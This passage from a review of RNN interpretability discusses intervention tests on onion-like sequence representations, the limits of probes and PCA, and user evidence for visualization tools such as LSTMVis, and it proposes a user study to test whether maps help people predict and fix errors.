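The test replaced one symbol with another by adding the difference between their learned vectors, scaled for the symbol's position, to the hidden state. In the example, replacing B with A adds 0.1 × (1, −1), which gives (1.11, 0). The table shows how often each kind of intervention produced the intended sequence.

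| Hidden units | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair of symbols | Scaled symbol vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Linear probes also failed to decode the sequence from the networks with 64 units, as did probes with a hidden layer. The only probes that succeeded recovered the symbols one at a time, using each to find the next. A failed probe therefore doesn't show that the information is absent. A PCA map would also miss most of the sequence, because in the example the third symbol contributes only a ten-thousandth as much variance as the first.

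The table also gives reason to be cautious about successful interventions, because an intervention can succeed under two different descriptions of the same network. Scaled symbol vectors worked in 94% of cases on the largest networks, although those networks have a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues think this is because the networks' gates also close in order, which a mixture of scales can imitate. Onion representations suit a task in which the network returns symbols in a fixed order, and the researchers leave open whether such representations occur in models trained on real text.

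### Evidence from users

A map that does not fully explain the network can still be useful if it helps people predict or repair errors. There is little evidence on whether maps do this. Strobelt and colleagues tracked the use of LSTMVis for 300 days after its release. They counted about 5,600 visitors in the first week and 19,500 page views over the whole period. About 400 programmers marked the code as a favourite, and more than 95 made their own copies. Only about 10% of visitors tried the online demonstration, and most of those kept to the datasets from the introductory video.

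These numbers measure interest, but users' comments did improve the tool. For instance, they led the team to add the model's top predictions beside each word. A genomics researcher used the tool to examine a network that predicts where proteins bind to DNA. He noticed that one layer was using very few of its units and that another showed artefacts from a badly aligned layer. Strobelt and colleagues say this helped in designing later experiments, but they do not report whether the network's predictions improved.

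DeepSeer's user study came closer, but its participants had to explain errors they could already see. The restaurant-review case in RNNVis did lead to a more accurate network, but the tool's developers made the repair themselves. Simply counting the positive and negative reviews would also have revealed the imbalance in the training data.

Researchers could test a map directly by giving one group of people the map and another group only the texts and outputs, then asking both to predict the network's output on new texts. Half of these texts should be ones the network gets wrong. Otherwise, participants could score 85% on a classifier with 85% accuracy by always predicting the correct class. To test whether the map helps people fix the network, both groups could choose changes to the training data, and the researchers would compare the retrained networks on texts neither group had seen.
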